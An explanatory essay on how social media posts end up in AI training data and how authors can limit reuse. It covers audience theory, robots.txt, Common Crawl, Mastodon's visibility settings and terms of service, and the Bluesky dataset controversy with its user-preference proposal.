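# Social media posts as AI training data: audience settings, opt-out signals and consent

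## What it means to post to an audience, and how reuse can be limited

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Some of that text is social media posts, which people wrote for other people to read. Whether and how people who post can limit the use of their posts as training data is disputed on the social networks Mastodon and Bluesky, among European regulators, and in American and German courts.

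Somebody wrote on the recipe site Allrecipes that a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée was "basically a peanut flavoured cream" on top of some jam, and that Tony, one of the Wedgwood chefs, had suggested sprinkling crushed peanuts over it. In October 2021 a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk, copied the page. The note is now the sample record in the *FineWeb Datasheet*, which documents a collection of web text that the AI company Hugging Face assembled for training language models. The writer presumably wanted cooks to read the note, but anyone with a browser could read it, as could any program that had the page's address. That access leaves open the question of who else may use the note, and for what.

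The answer hardly matters for a post about a dessert, but it matters more for one about an illness or a divorce. The only personal details masked in FineWeb were email addresses and public IP addresses, so the name Tony stayed in the dataset.

### Intended readers and possible readers

Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, asked Twitter users whom they pictured reading their tweets, and received 226 replies from 181 people. They sought variety rather than a representative sample. One respondent thought of "a room filled with friends". Others pictured a fellow nerd, their fans, or only themselves. Marwick and boyd call this mental picture the imagined audience. They argue that people need one because "anyone" is too vague a reader to guide their choice of tone, vocabulary or subject.

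An author's idea of who will see a post can be badly wrong. Anyone, with or without an account, could read a public Twitter account's tweets, and followers could copy them to places the writer never saw. Few people read any given tweet, but the writer does not know who they are. So a post has the audience its author imagines, a usually small group that reads it, and a far larger set of people and programs that can fetch it.

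People talk one way in a job interview and another way in a bar. On a social network, an employer, a parent and a drinking companion may all see the same post. Marwick and boyd call this flattening of several audiences into one "context collapse". Privacy settings alone do not solve it, since even a closed account mixes colleagues with family. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya point out in *Privacy in Public?* that, over time, the record preserves a post's exact words but loses its context, such as that it was a joke to a friend when the account had three followers.

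None of this shows that people who post publicly think their posts are private. Several of the Twitter users knew their tweets were public, and one tweeted only what they would say in a lobby. But the unwelcome readers they guarded against were parents, partners and bosses. Someone can accept that strangers may read their posts without ever having considered a program that copies and keeps everything. Whether not having considered this gives the writer any claim is a separate question. The theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from, is one attempt to answer it.

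### From post to model

A crawl is usually the first step in getting a post into a model. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, and many developers also rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published free copies of the web for more than fifteen years. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.2 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, all fetched between 6 and 19 November.

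Those copies go into an archive. Dataset builders discard unwanted web addresses, extract the main text of each page, sort it by language, and filter out near-duplicates and repetitive or low-quality writing. Hugging Face did this to pages that Common Crawl had gathered from 2013 to 2024. A developer then trains a model on the result, adjusting the model's numerical weights until it predicts the next piece of text well. Models memorise some passages but don't keep a copy of every post. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya cite work in which researchers extracted names, phone numbers and street addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

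Refusing reuse is most effective before a crawler copies the post. A crawler can't copy a post that has already been deleted, and a login page stops a crawler that has no account. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), writes that the organization's crawler, CCBot, never logs in to websites and obeys robots.txt, the file that specifies which of a website's pages crawlers may fetch.

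Deleting the original does not remove the copy from the archive. Skrenta explains that Common Crawl cannot edit its published files without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, the organisation leaves the pages out of later crawls and makes them unreachable through its public search tools. Publishers regard this as inadequate. In *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, Tobitt (2026) describes a legal letter from the trade body Digital Content Next demanding removal of past material, and cites a report in *The Atlantic* that articles from publishers who had requested removal were still available. Skrenta denies misleading anyone, but the two sides largely agree that a page can be removed from the index and remain in the files.

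Copies of a post also don't show whether its author has refused reuse. Common Crawl (2025) says it began publishing a register of legal opt-out requests because many downstream users did not know about them. The register lists requests from publishers, but ordinary people withdraw posts by deleting them, and they do so often. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya rechecked samples of tweets about the 2020 US presidential election and could open only 54% of them. Users had deleted about 22%, and another 4% or so came from accounts since made private or deactivated. Suspended accounts made up the rest. The researchers say election tweets probably disappear faster than most. They suggest treating a deletion as an implied opt-out, which seems to me to describe what people want, but an archive file made before the deletion has no record of it.

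Dataset builders can honor a site's refusal even if it came after the site was crawled. Most builders who follow robots.txt apply only the version in place on the day of the crawl, according to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model. The Apertus team instead fetched the January 2025 robots.txt files of the largest sites in its data and dropped every page that those files closed to AI crawlers, including pages crawled as early as 2013. The filtering removed an estimated 8% of the English text and 4% of the multilingual text.

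Filtering by robots.txt requires the address of the original page. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that some image collections keep only the address of a hosting service, which makes the filtering impossible. The amount removed also depends on how a collector treats sites missing from its robots.txt database. In MINT-1T, a large collection of web images and text, excluding the sites known to refuse removed roughly 2% of the images, while keeping only images from sites in the team's database would have removed roughly 96%. Because the filter relies on each site's robots.txt, it also can't exclude a single post that a person has deleted from a site that allows crawlers.

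Once a model has been trained on a post, very little can be done to remove the post's influence. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that real "unlearning" means producing a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same dataset without the material to be removed. An exact match is rarely attainable for large models. Most techniques called unlearning only make a model refuse certain questions or make certain outputs less likely, and paraphrasing the question or training the model a little further can bring the supposedly forgotten material back. Someone who opts out after training can therefore realistically hope only to keep their material out of the next model, and even that may be optimistic. The Apertus team built version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0, so if a site opted out in between, its content is absent from the new data,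 but whatever version 1.0 learned from it carries over.

### Four kinds of limit

People who want to restrict reuse have four rather different things available to them, and the differences show when a collector pays no attention.

An access control is a technical measure that stops a reader or program from obtaining content, such as a password, a list of approved followers or a test that screens out bots. A collector it blocks can get the content only by defeating the measure, for instance by disguising a bot as a person, and that can itself be unlawful. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb of a ruling in Reddit's suit against the scraping company SerpApi, the court accepted at an early stage that bot-screening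 can qualify as such a measure even where human visitors may read the same text.

A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of which uses are wanted or unwanted. The best-known example, robots.txt, blocks nothing, so a collector can ignore it and still obtain the page. Ignoring it also seems to have few legal consequences, at least under the DMCA. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring its robots.txt files. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed the claim, comparing the files to a "keep off the grass" sign. Days later, in *Opinion & Order*, the judge, Stein (2025), refused to let the publisher file an amended complaint. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that the decision is narrow. It settles one section of one statute and leaves open how trespass or computer-access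 law would treat ignoring the file.

A site's terms of use often forbid scraping, the automated copying of its content. These terms do not make copying any harder, but the site may have a claim for breach of contract if a court finds that the scraper agreed to them or had sufficient notice of them. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that a site that blocks bots through robots.txt very likely has terms against scraping as well, so a scraper that ignores the file risks breaching them. If that argument succeeds, the file could serve as evidence for the claim, even though it has no legal force of its own. The claim would normally belong to the site, because the person who wrote the post has no agreement with the scraper to enforce.

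Community norms, the shared expectations about what people do with one another's posts, can also limit reuse. Marwick and boyd compare them to the norm against eavesdropping, since a conversation in a café is private largely because the people at the next table cooperate. A collector who breaks such a norm faces anger and a damaged reputation only if somebody finds out, and these consequences matter only if the collector cares. Professional norms can be just as weak. Under the American Sociological Association's code of ethics, members should protect confidentiality even in public data, but Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya describe the code as non-enforceable. Collectors may also sincerely hold a contrary norm. Tobitt quotes Skrenta telling *The Atlantic* that publishers who did not want their content on the internet should not have put it there.

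A visibility setting, which lets an author choose who is meant to see a post or an account, is an access control only if the server refuses to deliver the post to anyone else. If the setting changes only where the post appears, any program that has the address can still open the page, and the author is relying on other people's restraint.

### What a robots.txt file does

Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, when the worry was search engines and other early crawlers. This file blocks one AI crawler and admits all others:

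```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

OpenAI uses the GPTBot crawler to collect training data. The slash after "Disallow" matches every address on the site, so the top two lines are a request that GPTBot fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for every crawler without its own entry.

The rules identify each crawler by the name it supplies. A crawler that launches next month under a new name falls under the asterisk rule and may fetch everything. So may CCBot, which can copy the whole site into Common Crawl's archive, where OpenAI or anyone else can download it. Companies also run several crawlers for different purposes. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) lists GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot as gathering training data, OAI-SearchBot as serving AI search, and ChatGPT-User as fetching pages when a user asks a question. An operator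 who wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data has to know these names and keep up with changes. In that study's sample, 64.1% of robots.txt files contained only catch-all rules, which don't distinguish between crawlers.

The file also belongs to a site, and the site's operator writes it and keeps it at the top level. The operator could in principle list the address of a single member's page, but the member cannot add that line. If someone reposts the member's words on another site, that site's file governs the copy. A person who posts on a large platform thus has, at best, delegated consent, in which the platform expresses one preference for all its users, whatever each of them thinks.

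A robots.txt file can ask crawlers to stay away from pages but cannot block them. In *RFC 9309*, the 2022 specification, Koster, Illyes and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules and that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." They advise anyone who needs to control access to use authentication, and warn that listing a page in the file makes its location public. If a site has no robots.txt file, a crawler may fetch any page. *Putting GenAI on Notice* reasonably objects to treating a missing file as permission, since the owner may not have heard of the protocol or may not know that anyone is scraping the site. The rules also cover only fetching, not what a collector may do with a page afterwards. Newer opt-out formats try to fill that gap by naming uses such as AI training.

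### Who is collecting

How well these limits can work depends on the collector's relationship to the platform. Robots.txt, bot screening and anti-scraping terms are meant to restrain outside scrapers, which have no arrangement with the platform or the author.

A licensee has the platform's permission to use posts, so its use is limited by contract rather than by blocks against scrapers. Reddit, for example, has agreements covering the use of its content in Google's search results and in AI tools from Google and OpenAI. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, Reddit's complaint cites restrictions on use and duties to guard against unauthorised access. Reddit's users do not take part in negotiating these agreements; they granted Reddit rights in their posts when they accepted the user agreement. This is a reason for some caution when a platform presents its barriers as protection for users. The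 barriers may well protect them, and the court took seriously the harm to people who delete sensitive posts. But keeping scrapers out also makes a licence worth buying, and the court found it plausible that scraping had cost Reddit licence fees.

A platform that trains on its own users' posts does not need a crawler, because the posts are already in its databases, including many that outsiders cannot open. The platform also wrote both the terms and the robots.txt file, which gives instructions only to outside crawlers. Users who object can invoke data protection law where it applies, hold the company to its own promises, use an objection form if there is one, or leave.

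## Mastodon: visibility settings and the disputes over scraping

On the social network Mastodon, no single company holds everyone's posts. Mastodon is free software that anyone can install on a server, where they can let people open accounts and set the rules. The servers exchange posts with one another, and with servers running other programs, through a protocol called ActivityPub. Users call the whole network the fediverse. The organisation that develops the software, also named Mastodon, runs only two servers, mastodon.social and mastodon.online. mastodon.help's *Single Instance view* (2026) recorded 3.38 million accounts on mastodon.social at the end of August 2026, about 266,000 of them active in the previous month. That server's list of known servers had 122,731 entries.

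A single post may therefore be stored on dozens of servers whose owners have never dealt with each other. The author chooses its audience once, on one server, and the software on every other server that receives the post has to interpret that choice.

### The four audiences

Mastodon's user guide, updated in July 2026, lists four visibility settings for posts, with "public" as the default. A separate Mastodon technical page explains how the software encodes each setting in a post's "to" and "cc" fields.

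| Setting | Address fields | Where the post appears | Who can open its page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public address in "to" | Search results, trending and live feeds, the author's profile, home feeds | Anyone |
| Quiet public (formerly "unlisted") | Public address in "cc" | The author's profile and home feeds | Anyone |
| Followers | Follower list in "to" or "cc", no public address | Profile and home feeds, but only for followers and people mentioned | Followers and people mentioned, once logged in |
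| Private mention (formerly "specific people") | Only the people mentioned | Notifications of the people mentioned | The people mentioned, once logged in |

Much as in email, a post has recipients, and its author's software can add more under "cc". NodeBB's *Public and Private Visibility*, a guide to forum software that also uses ActivityPub, describes a special recipient, the "public address", which marks a post as meant for everybody.

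The ActivityPub protocol mostly concerns delivery. According to W3C's *ActivityPub errata*, a list of corrections from the standards body behind the protocol, servers should deliver a post to the people and lists in its address fields, and may filter posts for privacy. trwnh wiki's *audience and addressing* defines "to" as the primary audience and "cc" as the secondary one. Neither definition covers keeping a post out of search results. Mastodon added that meaning by calculating a post's visibility level from which field contains the public address.

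A quiet public post differs from a public one in where one address is placed, and other software can handle that placement differently. GoToSocial, another program for running a fediverse server, keeps unlisted (quiet public) posts off the author's public profile and gives them no public web page. Mastodon shows them on the profile and gives each one a public page. Choosing quiet public on Mastodon keeps a post out of search and live feeds, but anyone with the link, including a crawler, can open it without logging in.

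The two narrower settings, followers-only and private mentions, are access controls, because the author's server shows the page only to eligible readers who are logged in. But a followers-only post has little protection if the author accepts new followers automatically, since anybody can follow the account and read its past posts. Authors also can't make old public posts private. Private mentions are unencrypted, so the people who run the sender's and recipients' servers may be able to read them.

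A followers-only post also depends on the good faith of the administrators whose servers receive it. The author's server addresses the post to the follower list as a whole, and each receiving server works out which of its own users are on the list. Because the two servers' records can come to differ, the sending server can attach a digest, a short code computed from the identifiers of all the author's followers on the receiving server. If the receiving server's records produce a different code, it can send a signed request for the correct names and repair its list. This check catches mistakes, but it doesn't prevent an administrator from deliberately making the post public.

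### Account flags and signed requests

Users can also set two preferences for a whole account. The "discoverable" flag covers features such as the profile directory, and the "indexable" flag covers full-text search of the account's public posts. Mastodon sends both to other servers as part of the user's profile. Its technical page recommends, but does not require, that developers of discovery and search tools respect them.

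These flags show whether someone wants to be found. They are a poor guide to what that person thinks about AI training, because someone may want strangers to find a post by searching and still object to a company building a model from it. The profile and post properties that Mastodon documented in March 2026 include none for training. The software changes reported in Mastodon's *Trunk & Tidbits, July 2026* (2026), such as encrypted storage for servers' signing keys and support for a newer kind of request signature, don't add one.

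A server in "secure mode" requires a cryptographic signature on every request from another server, even a request for a public post. The signature identifies the requesting server, so the server receiving the request can refuse it if its administrator has blocked the sender. A stricter option, limited federation mode, also uses these signatures but refuses every server except those an administrator has approved.

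Secure mode only governs requests between servers, so a crawler can still open the public web page like any other visitor. Mastodon also publishes public posts as RSS feeds, which are lists of recent items that any program can read. In a discussion about scraping that the writer Erin Kissane started on the fediverse, one participant had assumed that locking down their server would turn those feeds off, but discovered that it hadn't.

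### One post on forty servers

Suppose Alice writes a public post on a server whose robots.txt file disallows every known AI crawler. She has followers on forty other servers, and each of those servers stores a copy of the post. Thirty-nine of them also disallow AI crawlers, but one allows them all.

An AI company's crawler that always obeys robots.txt visits the fortieth server, whose robots.txt doesn't block it, and copies the post. The crawler never visits Alice's server, so her administrator sees nothing in the logs. A dataset builder who later filters by robots.txt, as the Apertus team did, would check the fortieth server's file because the copy came from there.

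An administrator may sincerely believe a server is closed to AI companies even if its robots.txt file names only some of their crawlers. The file on sc.sigmaris.info, a fediverse server, refuses OpenAI's GPTBot but names no other AI crawler. GoToSocial's *Robots.txt* describes a file that comes with the software and tries to block known AI scrapers, using a list that volunteers maintain and the developers copy over by hand.

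Whether the crawler finds Alice's post there depends on the software. If the fortieth server runs Mastodon, it redirects browsers from the copy's permanent link to Alice's own server, which gives her some protection. Other programs show the copy directly. For example, Kissane's whole discussion thread, with replies from people on several servers, is readable without a login on a server that isn't Kissane's.

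| What Alice or her server has set | Does it reach the fortieth server? | Who can enforce it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility setting | Yes, in the post's address fields | The fortieth server's administrator, through its software |
| Discoverable and indexable flags | Yes, with her profile | Whoever builds the search or discovery tool |
| A later deletion | Yes, as a separate message | The fortieth server's administrator |
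| robots.txt | No | Nobody; only the fortieth server's own file applies |
| Signed requests | No | Nobody; they protect only Alice's server |
| Terms of use | No | Doubtful, unless the fortieth server's administrator has agreed to them |

Deletion works better inside the fediverse than outside it. When Alice deletes the post, her server can notify the other servers, and those running Mastodon remove the post from their databases when they receive the notice. The AI company gets no notice because its crawler copied a web page without taking part in the exchange between servers.

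Alice's administrator can ask the fortieth administrator to change the robots.txt file. If that fails, her administrator can only block the fortieth server and use secure mode to refuse its requests for her posts. This cuts Alice off from her followers there and doesn't remove copies already made. Her administrator would also have to do this for every server with a permissive file, and mastodon.social's list has more than a hundred thousand servers, so no administrator will check them all.

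If Alice had chosen the followers setting, the post's address fields would have carried the restriction, and a fortieth server running well-behaved software would have shown the post only to her followers and anyone she mentioned. According to Mastodon's documentation, when the software gathers the replies in a conversation, it does not fetch followers-only posts, private mentions or posts from servers that require authorisation, unless somebody on the receiving server already follows the author. The fediverse therefore already has a restriction that travels with a post and that ordinary servers enforce. But if Alice uses it against crawlers, strangers cannot read her post and her followers cannot boost it, which is Mastodon's word for passing it on.

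### Researchers, Maven and the Meta list

Collecting fediverse posts was contentious before anyone worried much about chatbots, and researchers were among the collectors. In *Collecting Archiving Mastodon Data*, Breuer, Waehner and colleagues (2024) asked how researchers could use Mastodon posts in a way that meets users' expectations. Servers' published rules are one guide to those expectations. Breuer and colleagues searched the rules for words related to research, scraping, ethics and consent, and found matches on 508 servers, or 11.62% of those they examined.

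That figure probably overstates how many servers had a rule against collection. The search terms included "copy", "study" and anything beginning with "collect", and a rule can contain one of these words without forbidding anything. Even so, almost nine in ten servers had published no matching rules. Their users may have held strong views about scraping, but an outsider could not have learned those views from the server rules.

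In 2024 the social platform Maven imported public posts from the fediverse and used machine learning to label them by topic. Maven's defenders said it had only done what the protocol allows, since every fediverse server downloads other servers' posts and adds its own information. They also noted that search engines crawl and classify the same pages.

Some people complained that private messages had leaked, and others disliked how the public posts looked on Maven. One participant in Kissane's thread objected that the imported posts had no links back to their sources, so they seemed to belong to Maven and not to a network of sites. Someone speaking for Maven answered that the missing links were unintentional. Kissane wondered, without offering it as a defence, how much of the anger arose because Maven was unfinished. The participant who had objected to the missing links recalled that an earlier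 project, Content Nation, had been treated harshly while it was still under development, although people browsing the site couldn't easily tell that it was.

Labelling posts so that people can find them is very different from training a language model on them, and Maven's labels sound fairly harmless. But the episode showed that a newcomer could follow the specification and still offend many of the people whose posts it displayed. The missing link back was a concrete complaint that Maven could fix.

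The next dispute was about training, and the facts were much less certain. In August 2025 Dropsite News published a leaked document that it described as a list of sites Meta had scraped to train its AI models. *Defenses against scraping, from Meta and others?*, a discussion on a forum for fediverse developers, quotes Dropsite as saying the list covered roughly 100,000 leading websites and content delivery addresses. We Distribute's *Is Meta Scraping the Fediverse for AI?* says the list ran to 1,659 pages of web addresses and that, according to Dropsite, the scraping ignored robots.txt entirely.

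A campaign account called FediPact went through the document and found many fediverse servers in it. We Distribute then ran its own keyword search, which returned 46 matches for Mastodon, 46 for the video software PeerTube and 6 for the forum software Lemmy. The search found only servers with the software's name in their address, so the document probably contained more. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the list was bogus and the story was wrong.

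We Distribute answers the question in its headline with "Almost definitely". It reasons that Meta has gathered training data from many other places, including books and independent websites, and that the fediverse is a public network. Those are decent reasons to expect Meta to have fediverse posts, but they are weaker evidence about this particular list. An address on a list does not show which pages a crawler took or whether anyone trained a model on them, and We Distribute says the lack of other public statements made the story hard to assess.

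Administrators had to consider their exposure to scraping whether or not the list was genuine. We Distribute told them to check it for their own server and for any server they exchanged posts with, because cached copies could be exposed there. Administrators could write terms against scraping, send Meta a removal request or a European data protection complaint, and refuse crawlers in robots.txt. They could also install Anubis, a program that screens incoming traffic. As a last resort, We Distribute suggested feeding suspected AI crawlers compressed files that expand enormously when opened. Apart from the requests and complaints to Meta, these measures protect only the server that adopts them, not copies of its posts on other servers. We Distribute doubted that Meta would act on the requests or complaints.

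### Mastodon's terms of service

Two months before the list appeared, Mastodon had tried to forbid training by contract. Version 4.4 of the software let every server publish terms of service, and Mastodon planned a generator to draft them for administrators. It also wrote terms for its own two servers, to take effect on 1 July 2025. Mastodon told users by email that these terms would prohibit scraping for unauthorised purposes, such as archiving and training language models.

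The clause was broader than the email. Neowin's *Mastodon updates terms of service to ban AI model training* quotes it as barring users from using or developing "any spider, robot, cheat utility, scraper, offline reader" or similar tool to access the server, with exceptions for ordinary search engines, caching, and "human review and interaction". Read literally, the clause is hard to reconcile with federation, because every other fediverse server is an automated system that collects posts from Mastodon's. A generous reading of the last exception might cover federation, but it is strange to leave that to interpretation.

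Most of the objections were about other parts of the document. Connected Places' *Fediverse Report* lists an irrevocable licence to users' content, which would have survived the deletion of their accounts, and a binding arbitration clause, which the writer Cory Doctorow argued hard against. Critics also asked whom the terms covered once a post had been copied to another server. Members of the server social.coop worried about the draft that other administrators were going to receive, and one of them said in *Problematic new default TOS for Mastodon* that it was unclear how the new default would apply to existing servers.

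Eugen Rochko, then Mastodon's chief executive, answered that its lawyers had no experience with federated platforms. A longer version of the reply, which pulsewidth reposted on a Lemmy forum, adds that the lawyers were from outside Mastodon, worked for free and relied on it to explain how the network operated. It also says the draft had been around for about a year before anyone in the community raised the issue. By 20 June Mastodon had put the terms on hold for revision, according to a note of that date in its *Updating some legal features* (2025).

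Connected Places thought the licence and the arbitration clause would be easy to fix, but not the reach of the terms. *Sample/template terms for administrators of fediverse instances*, by the lawyer Neil Brown (2025), avoids part of this difficulty by covering only a server's registered users. Administrators who want to prohibit scraping by anyone else should write separate terms, and word them very carefully, because it is easy to accidentally ban something that ActivityPub requires.

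Mastodon started again with a new draft, inviting comments on it in *Trunk & Tidbits, September 2025* (2025). Brown helped write the final terms without charge, and they took effect on 31 August 2026. In *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, Kollmann (2026) says they apply only to people registered on mastodon.social and mastodon.online, and that Mastodon neither can nor wants to dictate rules to servers it doesn't control. The announcement mentions users' responsibilities, ownership of content and the rights needed for federation, but not AI training. Mastodon planned a further revision for December 2026, to cover moderation, appeals and the European Union's Digital Services Act.

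If terms of this kind banned training, the ban could help against a scraper who opens an account to see more than the public can, but it would do little about a crawler that reads public pages without signing up. Reddit's lawsuits have tested whether any site's terms can bind such a visitor. On the other servers, administrators would have to adopt and enforce their own terms. Kollmann mentions early ideas for a European non-profit that would offer them legal help, and says Mastodon may bring back the generator.

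Neil Brown has doubts about relying heavily on legal terms, and in a separate discussion asked whether anyone really wants "an overly-lawyered Fediverse" of contracts and threatened lawsuits. Users could state a licence or an objection in their profiles, which is easy but may achieve little. They could also attach it to each post as data, which would require changes to server software and apps, and continuing work to support them. Brown asked of both options what success would look like and what it would take. Someone replying in Brown's thread argued that legally enforceable terms could work across servers only if programs could read them, unless servers connected only to approved partners or blocked known offenders.

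### Unwritten rules and an open protocol

These episodes reflect a disagreement about where the rules of the fediverse should be set. During the Maven dispute, Kissane asked how people distinguish scraping from unexpected behavior by "non-Mastodon ActivityPub services functioning according to spec." Many who replied could not say, or disagreed about the distinction.

Derek Powazek found the periodic outrage mystifying. The protocol copies posts from server to server on purpose, Powazek wrote, yet people attack some new services for copying and praise others for implementing the protocol. Mark Tomczak concluded more generally that "Protocol is behavior". If people want to separate acceptable from unacceptable scraping, the protocol must be able to represent the difference. Checking whether each new program is scraping without consent will not scale, because servers exist to copy posts.

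This view has a fairness argument behind it as well as a practical one. A developer can comply with the specification and the server's terms and still face many people enforcing an unwritten rule. The search by Breuer and colleagues gives this complaint some support, since so few servers had published anything relevant.

The opposing view is that consent is a shared norm, which newcomers to any community are expected to learn by paying attention. The norm is also less hidden than critics suggest. Luis Villa remarked in the same thread that fediverse software already reflected much of its users' culture. It restricted search and had long lacked quote posts, which let someone display another person's post with their own comment on top. A developer who noticed these limits could have guessed that users were wary of having their words reused in new contexts. Kissane suspected that such confusion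 usually means technical capacities are obscuring a cultural norm, and observed that people slide easily from "you can do it" to "it's fine".

Some objections may not fit into a protocol. Villa passed on a remark from another discussion: "I used to create works, now I produce points in a corpus". Villa knew of no protocol, software or legal text that could capture this. A data field can record that Alice refuses AI training, but it is harder to see how one could record that she minds being treated as a data point, or which of the many possible uses of her post would make her feel that way.

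The norm does put pressure on some collectors. Maven wanted to show fediverse posts to people, and its representative was answering complaints in the conversation, so it had reason to care what fediverse users thought of it. But a company that trains a model on crawled pages doesn't need those users' cooperation and may never hear their objections.

A written, machine-readable rule would not physically stop such a company either. But unlike a norm, it could travel with the post from server to server, and it would take away the company's excuse that no one had objected.

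Mastodon has already built one of its unwritten rules into its software. Version 4.5 introduced quote posts, along with permissions for who may quote a post. The software reads a post's quoting policy as some combination of the public, the author's followers, the accounts the author follows and nobody, and it falls back on "nobody". A server that wants to quote a post sends a request for approval. The protocol can therefore carry an author's consent to a particular reuse, post by post, and cooperating software will request it. Extending this to AI training is difficult because crawlers take pages without requesting approval.

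Another way to limit scraping is to publish less. One contributor to *Defenses against scraping, from Meta and others?* compared the fediverse to a huge public square and argued for smaller, overlapping groups in which posts, like most everyday conversations, are not public by default. Another agreed that non-public posts resist scraping better, both technically and legally, and regretted that most people in the fediverse use Mastodon, which doesn't let them post only to their own server. This would work, at least against crawlers that don't log in. But many people joined Mastodon to post publicly, and they would have to give that up because someone else might scrape their posts.

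Stefan Bohacek's suggestion in Kissane's thread would let them stay. Each social media profile would have its own robots.txt file, so that people, rather than whoever runs the server, could set preferences for their public posts as website owners do for their pages. Mastodon has no such file, though Bluesky later proposed something similar.

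## Bluesky: the million-post dataset and the proposal for user preferences

Bluesky, a social network of short public posts, came closest to creating Stefan Bohacek's idea of a robots.txt file for each person. The Next Web's *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities as growth stalls* reported that it had 44.8 million users in 2026. Bluesky drafted a preference record for individual accounts in March 2025, four months after many of its users had learned from a dispute over a dataset how easily anyone could collect their posts.

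### One stream for the whole network

Bluesky is one of several apps that share the AT Protocol. Each account's posts, likes, follows and blocks are stored on a host server run by Bluesky or someone else. Servers called relays gather the data from all the hosts and rebroadcast it as one continuous stream, the firehose. AT Protocol's *The Atproto Spaces Alpha is Live* (2026) describes this data as public by design and the firehose as something anyone can tap into. The data is open so that a developer who dislikes Bluesky's app can build another one that shows the same posts, without Bluesky's permission.

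Posts are easier to collect in bulk from Bluesky than from Mastodon. The essay *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* points out that someone who wants all of Mastodon has to visit thousands of servers, whereas Bluesky has one central point of access. A program reading the firehose doesn't fetch web pages, so it never encounters a robots.txt file, and the posts arrive as structured records with the author and time attached. Collection need not cost much either. In May 2025 Bryan Newbold of the Bluesky team published a post titled "A Full-Network Relay for $34 a Month", which appears in mackuba's *ATProto blog posts collection* (2025). In August 2026 AT Protocol's *Blog* announced a new version of Jetstream, another service for reading the stream, with "network replay", which should make older posts easier to obtain.

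Bluesky has no equivalent of Mastodon's followers-only posts, so users can't keep their posts out of the stream by choosing a narrower audience. In *Visibility preferences*, Bluesky acknowledges that every post is technically accessible to anyone.

### One million posts, then 298 million

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded one million Bluesky posts to the company's website, where people share datasets and models. 404 Media reported that the posts came from the firehose and that the dataset showed who had written each one and when. Its description listed training and testing language models as possible uses and excluded others, such as impersonating people or extracting personal information about them.

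Hundreds of people replied, most of them furious. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. Van Strien took the data down on 27 November, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). Van Strien apologised on Bluesky, writing that the aim had been to support tools for the platform, but that the approach "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

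Larger datasets followed within about a week. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* found datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts on Hugging Face, and at least six others. The pseudonymous maker of the largest had written an imaginary argument in which someone whose posts were included complained and was told, "Then don't post." By 19 December another user, Aranym, was sharing datasets of 30, 40 and 50 million posts.

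The removal took the file off one website, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies, and anyone who had missed it could make another from the same stream. The publicity may well have increased the number of copies. 404 Media describes the people who made later datasets as trolling users and trying to outdo one another, though some of them would probably have collected the posts anyway.

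The protest also worked on the collector who was easiest to reach, since Van Strien announced the dataset on Bluesky under a real name and read the replies. A company that records the firehose for its own model doesn't need to announce it, so it gets no replies. If developers concluded that they should keep quiet about their datasets, users are probably worse off, because they can at least search a public dataset for their own posts.

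Commenters on the two-million-post dataset pointed to Bluesky's developer guidelines, which require services to have a way of deleting content when a user asks. Whoever publishes a downloadable file can't delete posts from copies other people already have. The dataset's size was not the main complaint. Earlier in 2024, researchers studying misinformation had used a dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts, but they had anonymised it and explained how people could ask to be excluded.

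Others said the collection broke European data protection law. Neil Brown, the lawyer who later worked on Mastodon's terms, told 404 Media that processing Europeans' data does not by itself make someone subject to that law. But he also rejected the argument that personal data becomes "fair game" once someone has made it public.

In response to the million-post dataset, Bluesky said it wanted to give users a way to tell outside developers whether they consented to the use of their posts. The company compared itself to the open web, where robots.txt files don't always stop crawlers. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote, "Let's make informed consent a real thing."

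### Proposal 0008, field by field

Bluesky responded with "User Intents for Data Reuse", number 0008 in its series of protocol proposals. The proposal would let users publicly record, for each account, their preferences about four kinds of data reuse.

| Category | Field in the record | What the user allows or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | `syntheticContentGeneration` | Use of the account's public data for generative AI, including training |
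| Protocol bridging | `protocolBridging` | Copying posts or interactions into a different social network, such as the fediverse |
| Bulk datasets | `bulkDataset` | Inclusion in snapshots that someone redistributes publicly, even for a limited time |
| Public archiving | `publicAccessArchive` | Public access to the data through preservation projects such as the Wayback Machine |

Suppose Alice, whose Mastodon post ended up on forty servers, opens a Bluesky account. She refuses generative AI, welcomes archives and has no view on the rest. Her record might look like this:

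```
{
  "$type": "org.user-intents.declaration",
  "updatedAt": "2025-06-01T09:00:00Z",
  "syntheticContentGeneration": {
    "allow": false,
    "updatedAt": "2025-06-01T09:00:00Z"
  },
  "publicAccessArchive": {
    "allow": true,
    "updatedAt": "2025-06-01T09:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

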